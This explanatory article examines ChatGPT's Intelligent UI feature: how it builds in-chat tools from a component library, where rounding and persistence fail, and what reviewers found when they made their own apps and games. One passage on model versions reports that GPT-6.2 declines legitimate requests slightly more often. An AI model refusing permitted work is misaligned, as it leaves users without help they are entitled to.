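# Building custom apps in ChatGPT without coding

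## What ChatGPT's app-building feature is

Intelligent UI is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that puts working controls and graphics into its answers. (UI is short for user interface, the part of a program that people see and operate.) For example, someone who asks for help splitting a restaurant bill gets a small calculator inside the conversation, with settings for the tip and the number of people. Pathak (2026), in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, got one in a couple of seconds, and it also allowed uneven splits. If four people share a $120 bill with a 20 per cent tip, each owes $36. If a fifth person contributes, the user can change the number of people and see the new share, $28.80, without typing another question.

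OpenAI showed more elaborate examples when it launched the feature in October 2026. Wheatley's *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (2026) describes two from the press briefing. A question about how to assemble a seven-speed bicycle produced a picture of the whole bicycle, with buttons that open an explanation of each main part. A request for a lamb roast produced a recipe that recalculates the ingredients when the cook changes the number of guests. Digital Matters' guide for office staff, *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026), lists others from OpenAI's announcement: a road trip laid out on a map, a retirement savings calculator, a retro game, and a lesson on the Monty Hall problem (a probability puzzle) that lets the reader change an input and see the result.

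Some of these examples are much more like apps than others. The bicycle is closer to an encyclopedia entry that responds to taps, while the savings calculator and the game are ordinary programs that take input and compute something from it. OpenAI uses one name for all of these. ChatGPT picks the format for each answer and still answers simple questions in plain text. According to Wheatley, users can ask for an interactive version of an answer at any time, and Digital Matters found a setting on the web version that makes answers simpler.

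### Who can use it, and with which model

Almost anyone with a ChatGPT account can use the feature. The worldwide rollout began on 7 October 2026 for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and Free and Go followed from the next day. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* confirmed the 8 October start for free users. Go, Plus and Pro are paid plans for individuals, and Business and Enterprise are for organisations.

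| Plan | Feature available from | Model at launch | Model as of 24 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, Go | 8 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
| Plus, Pro, Business | 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Enterprise | 7 October 2026, subject to the employer's settings | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol |

Digital Matters noted that OpenAI's launch notes leave out Edu, the plan for universities and schools. The blog also found no setting that let employers turn off only Intelligent UI. At launch, an Enterprise administrator who wanted to disable it had to block GPT-6 Sol.

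Intelligent UI works only in Chat, the area of ChatGPT for ordinary conversations. It is not available in Work, which produces things like documents and spreadsheets, or in Codex, which writes software. Within Chat, users can choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Intelligent UI works at every level from Instant to Extra High, but not with the Pro reasoning option, which runs on a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers to the Pro plan therefore have Intelligent UI, but can't use it when they select Pro reasoning.

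Paying users have moved to a newer model since the launch. On 23 November, OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to the Chat tab. Schock (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users have it, but Free and Go users do not for now, and OpenAI has given no date for them. OpenAI has released several models with similar names in quick succession, and not all of them affect this feature. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra arrived in late October but is available only in Work and Codex, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

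It is hard to say how much this changes the tools themselves. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, lists gains in image understanding, instruction following and web research. Better instruction following should help someone who wants a calculator with particular fields. But Schock, citing OpenAI's safety and testing document for the model, reports that GPT-6.2 keeps more closely to OpenAI's defaults, even where users may legitimately depart from them, and declines legitimate requests slightly more often. Pathak's test appeared on 2 November, three weeks before the switch, so it describes the earlier generation.

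The feature's usage limits are not entirely clear. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026), OpenAI promised Free and Go users unlimited text chats, subject to guardrails against abuse, but kept limits on file uploads, images and "other tools". A bill splitter could count as either a text chat or a tool. The launch entry of 7 October gives no separate allowance for interactive answers. OpenAI loosened usage limits later that month, but only for Work, Codex and ChatGPT Sites, a separate feature for publishing web pages.

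### What "app" and "without coding" mean here

In its launch entry, OpenAI describes "tools you can use directly in the conversation". Reviewers have been more willing to say "app". On 7 November, the technology site TechRadar described the feature as building custom apps in seconds without coding, and its reviewer made six. Pathak's headline uses the word too. The word matters because people have fairly definite expectations of an app, most of which have nothing to do with how it looks.

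To build an app in ChatGPT, the user describes the tool in ordinary language, without writing code, installing anything or renting a server. The model then puts the software together from a library of ready-made parts, such as buttons and charts. If the result is wrong, the user asks for a correction in another sentence.

This convenience has a drawback when the tool does arithmetic, because a person who cannot read code can check a savings calculator only by trying it on sums with known answers. Digital Matters advises employers that the tools look finished and official, so staff should check the numbers before they go into a budget or a board paper. A spreadsheet carries a similar risk, but anyone can click on a cell to see its formula.

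"App" can refer to either an in-chat tool or a stand-alone app. An in-chat tool is a small interactive program that appears inside a ChatGPT answer, such as the bill splitter. A stand-alone app has its own address or icon, and people can open it again outside the conversation that produced it. Intelligent UI makes in-chat tools, which can look very much like stand-alone apps. The differences tend to become noticeable only on the second or third use.

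Tools made in ChatGPT are harder to find again than apps on a phone's home screen. Pathak found no single place that collects them, so a user who wants last week's bill splitter has to find the conversation where they made it or ask for a new one.

Another is persistence, which means keeping what a user has entered for the next visit. Pathak wrote that the tools cannot store data beyond the session, after a coffee-brewing tool offered a journal for tasting notes but kept the entries only until the session ended. Digital Matters, citing OpenAI's help article, reports that some parts do keep their state, so a checklist can survive a page refresh, but that nothing carries over from one conversation to another. The most likely explanation seems to be that persistence depends on which parts the model used, which would make the two accounts compatible. This is awkward for users, because a journal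 and a checklist look equally permanent on the screen.

ChatGPT does save some interactive material. In September 2026, two weeks before Intelligent UI, OpenAI added flashcards that users flip and mark as known or unknown. ChatGPT saves each set in the user's library for later practice. OpenAI built saving into this single-purpose feature, but ChatGPT doesn't save the tools it composes on request in the same way, at least for now.

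In-chat tools also go out of date. Pathak asked for an app to follow Formula 1 and got an attractive panel with the schedule, the next race and some news. According to small print at the bottom, the panel would not update itself, so a fan would have to run the request again the following week. An ordinary sports app fetches new results whenever the user opens it.

How much this matters depends on the task. A bill splitter needs no memory or fresh data, and few people would need it again after everyone has paid. An in-chat tool may do everything an app from a store does for that task, with no download or advertisements. A household budget or training log is nearly useless without saved data, however well the model draws it. Pathak suggested "Interactive Answers" as a more realistic name for the feature. That name fits much of what OpenAI demonstrated, including the bicycle, though it slightly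 understates what the calculators do.

### Earlier ways to build inside ChatGPT

Before Intelligent UI, OpenAI had let outsiders build things within ChatGPT in at least two other ways. In November 2023 it introduced custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users could make without code by writing standing instructions in plain language and, optionally, uploading reference files. A language teacher could make one that drills pupils on irregular verbs and refuses to answer in English. But the maker could change only how the chatbot behaved, not what appeared on the screen. A custom GPT for splitting bills could do the sum, but the user had to send another message each time the number of diners changed.

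In *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK*, published on 6 October 2025, OpenAI invited outside developers to put their own apps into ChatGPT. The apps could display an interactive interface in the chat, but the software development kit (SDK) for building them was made for programmers. It builds on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets ChatGPT connect to outside tools and data. The first partners were Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Figma, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow. A user could start a message with "Spotify" and ask for a party playlist, or talk about buying a house and browse Zillow's listings on an interactive map in the chat. At first the apps were available to users on individual plans outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Business, enterprise and education customers got a preview that November.

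Anyone on those plans could use such an app, but making one required programming. Developers wrote the code for the interface and its logic, and OpenAI planned to review submissions before publishing them. Developers could also connect the app to their own servers, which Intelligent UI does not let its users do, so that customers could log in to their existing accounts. Spotify, for example, stores the playlists people make through its app, but Pathak's coffee journal had no comparable place to store tasting notes.

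"Apps in ChatGPT" can mean two different things. The 2025 kind are products made by companies, with a review process and a privacy policy. In the 2026 kind, the model creates a screen for one person's request. This is generally called a generated interface, and OpenAI was not the first to offer one. Wheatley compares OpenAI's version to the "Generative Interface" that Google introduced with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, and finds OpenAI's a little more colourful and heavier on graphics.

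### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on how well these tools do what people expect of an app is uneven. OpenAI's account is the main source on how the feature works internally, but the company chose its own examples, all of which succeed. Hands-on reviews, in which a journalist tries a few self-chosen tasks without a control group, can show that a particular tool broke but not how often tools break. Controlled experiments on generated interfaces can measure whether people prefer them to text or do better with them, but results from one company's system may not apply to another's. Security research covers flaws that a reviewer would probably miss, since a tool can work properly and still be unsafe. Figures on use and on the app market help show whether people are giving up the apps they already have, but this evidence is limited because the feature was only two months old in early December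 2026.

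## How ChatGPT builds an interface, by OpenAI's account

OpenAI explained how Intelligent UI works mainly in its launch post of 7 October 2026 and a press briefing the same day. Outsiders have little to check this account against. Three months before the launch, OpenAI had published almost nothing about how the ChatGPT website works, so Brotzky (2026), in *Reverse Engineering ChatGPT Web*, pieced it together from the code and network traffic that reach a visitor's browser. Someone could study Intelligent UI the same way, since part of it presumably runs in the browser too. That would reveal a good deal about the finished screens but very little about the model or its training.

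### From a request to a working screen

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 first determines whether plain text is enough. If it isn't, the model chooses components (the ready-made parts in the library) and arranges them with the text. A program called a compiler turns this arrangement into a screen the user can operate while the model is still generating the rest.

The first decision, whether to build an interface at all, depends on what the person is likely to do next. Someone who asks for 12.5 per cent of 84 needs one number, but someone splitting a restaurant bill may not yet know how many people are paying, so controls are more useful. According to *OpenAI全面上线GPT-6并推出智能界面，聊天框变身应用生成器* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, OpenAI trained GPT-6 specifically to judge when an answer needs a visual layout. Wheatley quotes OpenAI product manager Aarush Selvan as saying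 at the briefing that for planning a recipe or a trip, or learning something, "the most helpful answers aren't just text". A wrong decision is easy to correct, because ChatGPT will redo a text answer as an interactive one on request.

Choosing and arranging the components is harder. The interface for the lamb roast in OpenAI's briefing needed pictures of the dishes, a control for the number of guests and a list of ingredients. The ingredient amounts also had to change with the number of guests, so that a recipe calling for 2 kilograms of lamb for eight people would show 3 kilograms for twelve.

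OpenAI's system is closed, but a similar one can be inspected. In *OpenUI and IBM Bob*, Eisele (2026) built a viewer for activity reports using OpenUI, an open-source toolkit for generated interfaces, and Bob, an AI assistant from IBM. Eisele defined the components, and Bob selected and arranged them to suit the notes it received. A workshop report needs attendance figures and a count of completed exercises, while a report on a video needs a publication date, a link and perhaps a view count. From notes on a fictional workshop, Bob produced a report showing a total attendance of 50 (32 on site and 18 remote) and 41 completed exercises.

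Eisele was mainly interested in which decisions to leave to the model and which to put in ordinary code. For example, several section orders may be fine, but the total attendance has to equal 32 plus 18 in any layout. In an earlier version of the project, Eisele had Java code check the details that people typed into a form, and personally made the final decision to save the report. A developer can divide the work this way, but a ChatGPT user can't.

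The compiler carries out the last step. Compilers are programs that translate instructions from one formal language into another, usually one that a machine can run more directly. Most compilers work on a finished file, but this one has to start before the file is finished, because a language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A partly written slider is useless, so the compiler needs some way to tell when a component is complete enough to display, and to fit in the components that follow. In a bill splitter, for example, the heading and the box for the bill could appear before the model has written anything about the tip.

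### Why OpenAI uses a fixed library

GPT-6 could instead write each tool as a web page from scratch, using HTML for structure, CSS for appearance and JavaScript for behaviour. Many AI systems do this well. But even a plain slider takes a fair amount of code, since it has to respond to a mouse, a finger and a keyboard, and fit on both a phone and a large monitor. With a library, engineers write that code once, and the model only has to name the slider and give its settings, such as a label and a range.

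This is faster mainly because the model has less to write. The site that hosts *Introducing OUI-1* advertises that OpenUI's format, which was designed for streaming, uses up to 67 per cent fewer tokens than JSON, a common text format for structured data. With the full saving, a screen that took 900 tokens in JSON would take about 300, so a model that produces 100 tokens a second would finish in three seconds instead of nine. The figure is a vendor's best case and compares the format with JSON, not with freely written web code, but it gives a sense of how much the choice of format can matter.

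A library also makes the tools look and behave alike. For the older apps in ChatGPT, which outside companies build, OpenAI offers developers an optional library of buttons, cards, input controls and layout parts that match ChatGPT's style. It recommends the library to those who want consistent styling without rebuilding the basic parts. OpenAI's documentation also warns that the program displaying an app may lack a feature the app relies on, so the developers' code should check, for instance, whether it can open a pop-up window and show something else if it can't. With Intelligent UI, OpenAI controls both the components and the program that displays them, so it can presumably solve most such problems once for everyone.

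The drawback is that the model can't use a component the library doesn't have. Someone planning a wedding might want a seating chart with tables to drag around the room. If the library has no component for dragging, the nearest equivalent may be a guest list with a menu of table numbers beside each name. That would work, but it isn't the tool the person had in mind. Unusual visual designs are probably difficult for the same reason.

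It is hard to tell how strict this limit is. OpenAI's launch examples included a retro game, and it isn't obvious how to make one from buttons, tabs and charts. Either the library contains a more general component, such as a blank canvas to draw on, or the model can write some code itself. Writing code would make the tools much more flexible, but would bring back some of the unpredictability that a fixed library is meant to avoid.

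### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published the format in which GPT-6 writes its interfaces. It could be JSON, a special-purpose language like OpenUI's, or a restricted kind of web code. The format affects how far people can trust the results.

The bill splitter recalculates without another message to the model, so a formula must be running somewhere outside the conversation. OpenAI's engineers may have written and tested that formula as part of a component, in which case every bill splitter would do the same sum and errors would be rare. Or the model may write a new formula for each request, in which case each new tool could introduce a new mistake. The range of things people have made suggests that the model writes at least some of the logic itself, since no library could include a tested formula for every hobby. But this is an inference, and the published account doesn't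 settle it.

It is also unclear how the model gets its information about the library. Wheatley reports that the GPT-6 models were "pretrained" on the components, but may have used the word loosely. Strictly, pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If the model learned the library at any stage of training, ChatGPT would not need to include a description of every component at the start of each conversation, though adding new components might require more training.

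The alternative is to send the model a description of the library with every request, which makes the library easier to change but gives the model more text to process. The extra text may no longer be much of an obstacle. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI has improved its caching, which reuses work already done on repeated text, and that cached input can now cost a tenth as much as before. The article gives this as one reason OpenAI can afford to offer GPT-6 to its 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom presumably pay nothing.

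### A worked example: one bill, four people

The following example is an illustration, not a record of a tool that ChatGPT made. Four friends have a bill of $84.00 and want to leave a 12.5 per cent tip. The tool needs three inputs: the bill, the tip rate and the number of people. Its formula is

share = bill × (1 + tip rate ÷ 100) ÷ number of people

The tip is $10.50, which brings the total to $94.50, or $23.625 for each of the four people. Nobody can pay half a cent, so the tool has to round the share before displaying it. If it displays $23.63 and everyone pays that, the group pays $94.52, which is two cents too much.

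The two-cent error is small but instructive, because the inputs and formula are right and the display follows the usual rule for rounding. The error occurs because no instruction required the shares to add up to the total. A more careful version would charge two people $23.63 and two people $23.62, which comes to exactly $94.50.

Rounding also varies between programming languages. JavaScript's usual method for showing two decimal places turns 23.625 into 23.63. Python's built-in rounding function gives 23.62, because it rounds exact ties to the even digit, and this leaves the group two cents short. A user who asks for a bill splitter is unlikely to mention rounding, so the method depends on the model or on whoever wrote the component.

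The obvious precaution is to try the tool on a few other numbers. Here that works surprisingly badly:

| People | Exact share | Share displayed | Amount collected | Difference from $94.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $47.25 | $47.25 | $94.50 | none |
| 3 | $31.50 | $31.50 | $94.50 | none |
| 4 | $23.625 | $23.63 | $94.52 | $0.02 too much |
| 5 | $18.90 | $18.90 | $94.50 | none |
| 6 | $15.75 | $15.75 | $94.50 | none |
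| 7 | $13.50 | $13.50 | $94.50 | none |
| 8 | $11.8125 | $11.81 | $94.48 | $0.02 too little |

Someone who tested the tool with two, three, five, six and seven people would find it correct every time. The problem appears only with four people, the number the friends needed, and with eight.

The choice of component can cause larger errors. Suppose the model uses a slider for the tip that moves in whole percentages. The friends can't set 12.5 per cent, so they choose 13, which raises the total to $94.92 and each share to $23.73. The arithmetic is correct, but the tip is higher than they wanted. A box to type the number in would have avoided this, though it is less pleasant to use on a phone.

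The calculator could also make worse mistakes, such as adding a tip to a bill that already includes a service charge, which would cost this group an extra $10.50. In a text answer, the model would probably write out its steps, and a reader might notice the second charge. A calculator usually shows only the inputs and the result, so the mistake would be harder to notice. Asking ChatGPT to display the subtotal, the tip and the amount collected on separate lines would make all of these errors easier to spot.

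### How OpenAI trained the model to design

OpenAI says that GPT-6's interfaces were judged for clarity, usefulness and completeness during training. In this general kind of training, a model makes many attempts, each is scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that score well. The screens it designs therefore depend heavily on what earns a high score.

The three criteria don't explicitly include correct arithmetic. A sensible judge would presumably call a calculator with a wrong formula useless, but only after noticing the error. The splitter that collects $94.52 is clear, has every control it needs, and would seem useful to anyone who didn't add up the payments. To catch the error, someone would have to enter the right numbers and compare the result with the bill. Automated tests could do this at scale, and it would be helpful to know whether OpenAI used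 them.

A capable general model may be quite poor at writing interfaces in a special format until someone trains it to do so. In September 2026 OpenUI's makers released OUI-1, a model that writes interfaces in their format. They started with DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google, and trained it first on examples, then on its own output, and finally on 27 component libraries so that it wouldn't depend on any one of them. By OpenUI's own figures, OUI-1 scored 71.7 per cent on a benchmark for generated interfaces, 5.5 times DiffusionGemma's score, which was therefore about 13 per cent.

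OUI-1 is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so its score is a poor guide to how often GPT-6 fails. Its gain from training is more relevant, and makes OpenAI's claim to have trained GPT-6 specifically for this task easy to believe. How well that training worked is less clear. OpenAI admits that the model's design judgement still needs improvement, which is useful to know but doesn't tell users which requests are likely to go badly.

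### Answering before the reasoning is finished

Many current models reason before they answer, producing intermediate text in which they try out approaches and check facts while the user waits. OpenAI says that GPT-6 can start answering while it is still reasoning. Someone who asks for a plan for a week in Japan on a fixed budget might see advice on when to travel while the model is still working out train fares.

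ChatGPT has streamed its answers from the start, showing them piece by piece as the model writes, but streaming alone doesn't let the model start writing before it finishes reasoning. GPT-6 can write while it is still reasoning. Both techniques shorten the wait before something appears, but neither guarantees that the whole answer will be ready much sooner.

Starting early has a possible disadvantage, particularly for interactive tools, because later reasoning may show that the model's first idea was wrong. In text, the model can add a correction, which is slightly untidy but easy to follow. A bill splitter might need a different set of controls if it turns out that one of the four friends had only a coffee, and the first set would already be on the screen. It is unclear how ChatGPT handles this. It may wait longer before starting a tool than before starting a paragraph.

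### What the 44 per cent figure measures

The best-known number from the launch, 44 per cent, comes from OpenAI's internal evaluations. It compares how soon GPT-6 Instant and GPT-5.6 Instant, the previous model at the same low-reasoning setting, start answering questions that need a web search. It does not measure how fast ChatGPT builds a tool.

The 44 per cent gain is in the speed of search responses, but a bill splitter needs no web search, and most of the wait is probably for the model to write the tool. A reader could reasonably conclude that interfaces arrive 44 per cent faster, because OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the release promises faster answers and interactive experiences together. 虎嗅网 also reports the figure without the comparison or the restriction to Instant, immediately after explaining that a generated interface has to organise information in real time.

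Even for searches, "44 per cent faster" could mean that the wait fell by 44 per cent or that the speed rose by 44 per cent. If the old model took five seconds to start answering, the new one would start after 2.8 seconds in the first case and about 3.5 seconds in the second. Either improvement would be noticeable, but neither figure indicates when the answer will be complete or whether it will be right.

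OpenAI is well placed to make this kind of comparison because it can put the same questions to both models on the same equipment thousands of times, while an outsider's timings also depend on the internet connection and how busy the service is. There is no particular reason to doubt that GPT-6 Instant starts sooner on the questions OpenAI used. However, the company chose both the questions and what to compare. A comparison with its own previous model can show progress, but not whether an in-chat tool is as good as an app someone could download instead.

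The scores from training have a similar limit. They could show that GPT-6 makes clearer screens than an earlier model by OpenAI's standard, but it would take experiments with users to find out whether people understand more or make fewer mistakes with those screens. Accuracy would be easier to test. OpenAI could have the model make a thousand bill splitters, feed each one a few hundred bills with known answers, and count how many ever collect the wrong amount. That count would be more useful to someone splitting a restaurant bill than the 44 per cent figure, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

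## What reviewers found when they made their own apps

Reviewers began publishing tests of Intelligent UI about two weeks after its launch. Most of the tools they made worked, including a bill splitter, a trip planner and several arcade games. The clearest failures were a Formula 1 app that couldn't update itself and a coffee guide whose timer didn't work and whose journal didn't persist. The reviewers reached quite different verdicts, mostly because they asked for different things.

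### Four everyday apps

Pathak gave the feature a demanding test for the technology site Android Authority. Pathak made four requests drawn from everyday life to see whether in-chat tools could replace some of the small apps people already use.

Pathak's first request was for a Formula 1 app. Pathak follows the sport casually, mostly through highlights, and uses apps and websites for results and standings. ChatGPT's panel looked good but listed only the top three drivers, and users had to go to the official website for the rest of the standings or the full schedule. Pathak doesn't describe asking for the missing drivers, and a second request might well have added them. The panel also didn't update, which is a more serious problem because rewording the request probably wouldn't fix it, and a new panel each week might have a different layout.

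The bill splitter worked as intended, but Pathak wondered who needed it, since Apple's Siri AI can already work from a photo of the bill and let each person pay for what they ordered. The in-chat version seemed a reasonable choice for people who don't use Apple Cash, Apple's payment service, and are tired of apps full of ads. Pathak doesn't mention checking the sums, and an error of a cent or two, like the one in the $84 example, would be easy to miss in a quick trial.

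The coffee guide was the most ambitious of the four. Pathak makes coffee every morning with a fixed recipe, which stops working when the beans are unusual, such as a heavily fermented Colombian coffee. ChatGPT offered to build a brewing companion. It had presets for different coffees, settings to adjust by hand, a visual calculator, recipe steps, a timer and a journal for tasting notes. The timer didn't work, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the whole tool. Adding journal entries was easy, but they were kept only for that session.

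The calculator in a coffee guide only has to update when someone changes a number. For example, if the recipe uses 16 grams of water per gram of coffee, entering 15 grams of coffee gives 240 grams of water. A timer has to keep running while nobody touches the screen, and a journal has to keep its notes after the conversation closes. The broken timer looks like an ordinary bug, which another attempt or a better model might fix. The journal's failure to keep notes looks more like a limit of the feature, since nothing carries over between conversations.

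Pathak still liked the coffee guide's calculator and illustrated steps enough to consider asking for a one-off guide to a new coffee. To save presets and notes, though, Pathak would use a dedicated app such as BrewLog or build a custom tool with AI.

The last request, for a three-day trip to Goa built around food, went best. ChatGPT produced three tabs, with a timetable for each day, details of each place, what to order there, and a box to tick after the visit. It also asked which areas and activities Pathak preferred, then revised the plan and offered a budgeting tool for two people. Pathak found the questions and the budget particularly useful.

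Pathak judged the planner as a way to plan and doesn't report using it in Goa, so we don't know how well it would have worked as a travel app. On the trip, it would have had to save the ticks for three days, probably on a phone with a patchy connection. If a restaurant had closed since the model's information was current, going there would have been a wasted taxi ride, though a paper itinerary can be out of date too.

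### Ten retro games

Becca Caddy asked ChatGPT for five classic arcade games, then for a stranger version of each, for TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now create games you can play right inside a conversation*, published on 21 October 2026. The second round was the better test of whether ChatGPT could make something new, because programmers have published many versions of Snake and Tetris online, and its training data probably includes a lot of them.

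The plain versions of the games all worked. Snake had responsive controls and a speed slider. Caddy had expected Tetris to be glitchy, because so much happens at once, but it ran well from the start. The Space Invaders game looked and played much like the original, and the one based on Pac-Man, which ChatGPT named Maze Muncher, was quick and familiar. Pong came with easy, normal and hard settings that Caddy hadn't asked for.

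Caddy first ran into trouble with the second Snake game, a neon cyberpunk version with moving obstacles, power-ups and a speed increase every five points. ChatGPT replied with the program's code instead of a playable game. Caddy asked whether it could make the game playable in the conversation, and that worked. This was a small delay for a technology journalist, but someone who had never seen code might have assumed that the feature had failed or that they needed to install something. The reply also suggests that the model can write at least some games as ordinary code, though it doesn't prove that the playable version ran on the same code.

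The altered Tetris worked better. Caddy asked for the rules to change whenever the player cleared a line, such as by rotating the board, introducing odd-shaped blocks or giving the player a power that destroys part of the grid. ChatGPT managed this on the first attempt, and Caddy then thought of more rules to try.

The new Space Invaders, which ChatGPT called First Contact, is harder to judge. Caddy wanted to negotiate with the aliens as well as shoot them, with decisions between rounds that could unlock weapons, end the invasion or make the next attack worse. But Caddy never got past the first level, so could say little about whether the idea worked. Caddy blamed a lack of skill, which may be right, but the model may also have made the level too hard. A human designer would normally watch a few people play and adjust the difficulty. ChatGPT couldn't do that, so someone in Caddy's position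 would have to ask for an easier version and try again.

In the reworked Maze Muncher, the player was a small ghost hunter in a haunted 1980s arcade. Caddy asked for a surprise after every ten orbs collected, such as a shifting wall, a new passage or an extra ghost. The surprises came from the start instead, but Caddy enjoyed the result and thought ChatGPT had handled the request well.

As software, though, this was a mistake, because the game didn't follow a numerical rule in the request. If a café owner asked for a loyalty-card calculator that gives a free coffee after every ten purchases, and it gave free coffees from the first, the owner would call it broken. In a game, the same mistake makes the first minute more exciting, which is one reason to be careful about using games as evidence of how well the feature would build a budgeting app.

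Caddy also wanted a chaotic Pong in which every point would set off a random change. The ball might split in two, the paddles might shrink, gravity might shift or an obstacle might appear in the court. Random behaviour like this is hard to check by playing. If these four changes were equally likely, a player would have about a 24 per cent chance of not seeing the paddles shrink in the first five points, even if that change worked, and about a 6 per cent chance of not seeing it in the first ten. A player who stopped after a few points could easily fail to notice that one of the changes was broken.

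Snake and Tetris both need some kind of working clock, because the snake keeps moving and the blocks keep falling when the player does nothing. The image files in Pathak's article are dated 19 October, two days before Caddy's article appeared, so in-chat tools could keep time in that period, at least in some cases. The coffee timer therefore probably failed because of how ChatGPT built that particular tool. That is little reassurance to the user, who had already asked for a rebuild and had no obvious next step.

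### A price comparison in Greece

A third reviewer tried the feature on a more consequential task, choosing a telecoms contract. In *Το δωρεάν εργαλείο του ChatGPT δημιουργεί εφαρμογές στη στιγμή*, published on the Greek technology site Techmaniacs, Koumpouras (2026) asked for an interactive calculator to compare the cost of offers from two providers, ΔΕΗ Fiber and Telekom. ChatGPT made the calculator and also an interactive app for interior decoration, and Koumpouras considers both successful. Koumpouras is enthusiastic about the feature, concluding that it turns AI into an instant maker of small personal apps.

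It comes with the advice that users should supply exact data themselves if they want accurate results. For example, Techmaniacs was advertising a ΔΕΗ Fiber promotion at the time that included 24 months of free telephony and waived three monthly fees. A calculator that leaves out a detail like the waived fees can recommend the wrong telecoms contract.

Suppose one provider charges €30 a month with three months free, and another charges €27 a month with no extras. Over 24 months, the first costs 21 × €30 = €630 and the second costs 24 × €27 = €648, so the first is €18 cheaper. A calculator that ignores the free months would put the first at €720 and show the second as €72 cheaper. Its multiplication would still be right, and its buttons and charts would look the same, so the user would have to notice that it had no field for free months.

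A reviewer who calls a calculator successful may mean that it appeared and responded to changes, or that its answers matched the real cost of the contracts. The second is much harder to establish, because somebody has to check the answers by hand against the providers' terms. Koumpouras's advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to the user, because finding every fee and discount is often the tedious part of comparing contracts and the arithmetic is fairly easy.

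### TechRadar's six tools

Caddy wrote about the feature again on the same day, 7 November, in TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now build custom apps for you in seconds*. This time Caddy tested whether ChatGPT could make interactive tools that were helpful, not just entertaining. The six tools ranged from holiday planners to moral dilemmas, and Caddy calls the results surprising in the headline.

The surprise in the headline could be pleasant or unpleasant, so it is weak evidence of how well the tools worked. The choice of tasks is more informative. Holiday planning can be compared with the Goa trip, where the information matters as much as the controls. A moral dilemma is less like anything in the other tests. It has no agreed answer, so a reviewer has to judge whether the interactive version made the choice clearer than a few paragraphs would have. Letting ChatGPT choose the format also makes a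 fair test harder, since two people with the same question could get quite different tools.

### The results side by side

The table covers Pathak's four apps, nine of the games and the two Greek tools. "None reported" means that the reviewer described no faults, though the app may still have had some.

| Reviewer | Task | Outcome | Type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pathak | Formula 1 app | Attractive but incomplete | Missing information, no updating |
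| Pathak | Bill splitter | Worked | None reported |
| Pathak | Coffee guide | Calculator and steps useful, timer and journal not | Broken function, no persistence |
| Pathak | Goa trip planner | Useful | None reported |
| Caddy | Snake | Worked | None reported |
| Caddy | Neon Snake | Worked after a second request | Code in place of a playable game |
| Caddy | Tetris | Worked | None reported |
| Caddy | Tetris with changing rules | Worked | None reported |
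| Caddy | Space Invaders | Worked | None reported |
| Caddy | First Contact | Caddy could not pass the first level | Unclear |
| Caddy | Maze Muncher | Worked | None reported |
| Caddy | Haunted maze | Enjoyable | Ignored the ten-orb rule |
| Caddy | Pong | Worked | None reported |
| Koumpouras | Telecoms cost calculator | Made as requested | None reported |
| Koumpouras | Interior decoration app | Made as requested | None reported |

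Ten of the fifteen apps have no reported failure, four have at least one, and First Contact could be counted either way. Calling this a two-thirds success rate would be misleading, because nine of the fifteen are games made by one person and the failures vary widely in severity. Caddy had to send one extra message after receiving code instead of Neon Snake, while the coffee journal failed at its basic function of keeping a record.

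The successes also overlap with the examples OpenAI chose to show at launch. Pathak's bill splitter and Caddy's plain games closely match the company's own examples, and the Goa planner and the telecoms calculator resemble its road trip and savings calculator. The Formula 1 tracker, which went badly, is unlike any of the examples. The parts of the coffee guide that worked were its calculator and steps, which resemble OpenAI's adjustable recipe.

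OpenAI may have trained the model especially carefully on the kinds of tasks it planned to demonstrate, or it may have picked demonstrations that the model already did well. Either way, a request that resembles a launch example probably has a better chance of working than one that doesn't. But Koumpouras's decoration app had no close counterpart among those examples and still counted as a success.

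### Why the verdicts differ

The reviewers seem to disagree mostly because they built different kinds of apps. Caddy's games used no outside information, and players lost nothing important if they had to start again from zero. Pathak's Formula 1 app needed new results, and the coffee app needed notes saved from earlier weeks. Pathak's article would probably have been much more positive if it had covered only the bill splitter and the Goa planner, and Caddy's might well have been less so if the games had needed a league table that saved every player's best score.

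The number of parts may matter too. If each part of a tool worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a calculator with two parts would work completely about 90 per cent of the time, and a coffee guide with six about 74 per cent. These figures are invented, but the effect is familiar in software. Tetris is a counterexample, since it has many parts and ran well immediately, probably because the model's training data included many complete Tetris games and far fewer coffee guides.

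The reviewers' ChatGPT plans may also have affected the quality of their tools. ChatGPT ran different models on different plans, so two people who typed the same request could get different results. Pathak and Koumpouras both stress that the feature is free, but that doesn't establish which model made their tools. A stronger model might have repaired the timer or followed the ten-orb rule. It's much less likely to have made the journal permanent or kept the Formula 1 panel up to date, because those depend more on storage and a live connection than on the model's skill.

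Different expectations explain much of the remaining difference between the reviews. Pathak regularly used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and had already built dashboards for a share portfolio and a budgeting tool that Pathak still returns to and adjusts. These are large, rather clunky web pages and, according to Pathak, require a $20 subscription, but Pathak was used to AI-made tools that last. Caddy wanted recognisable, fun games, and a game that surprises the player too early can still meet that standard.

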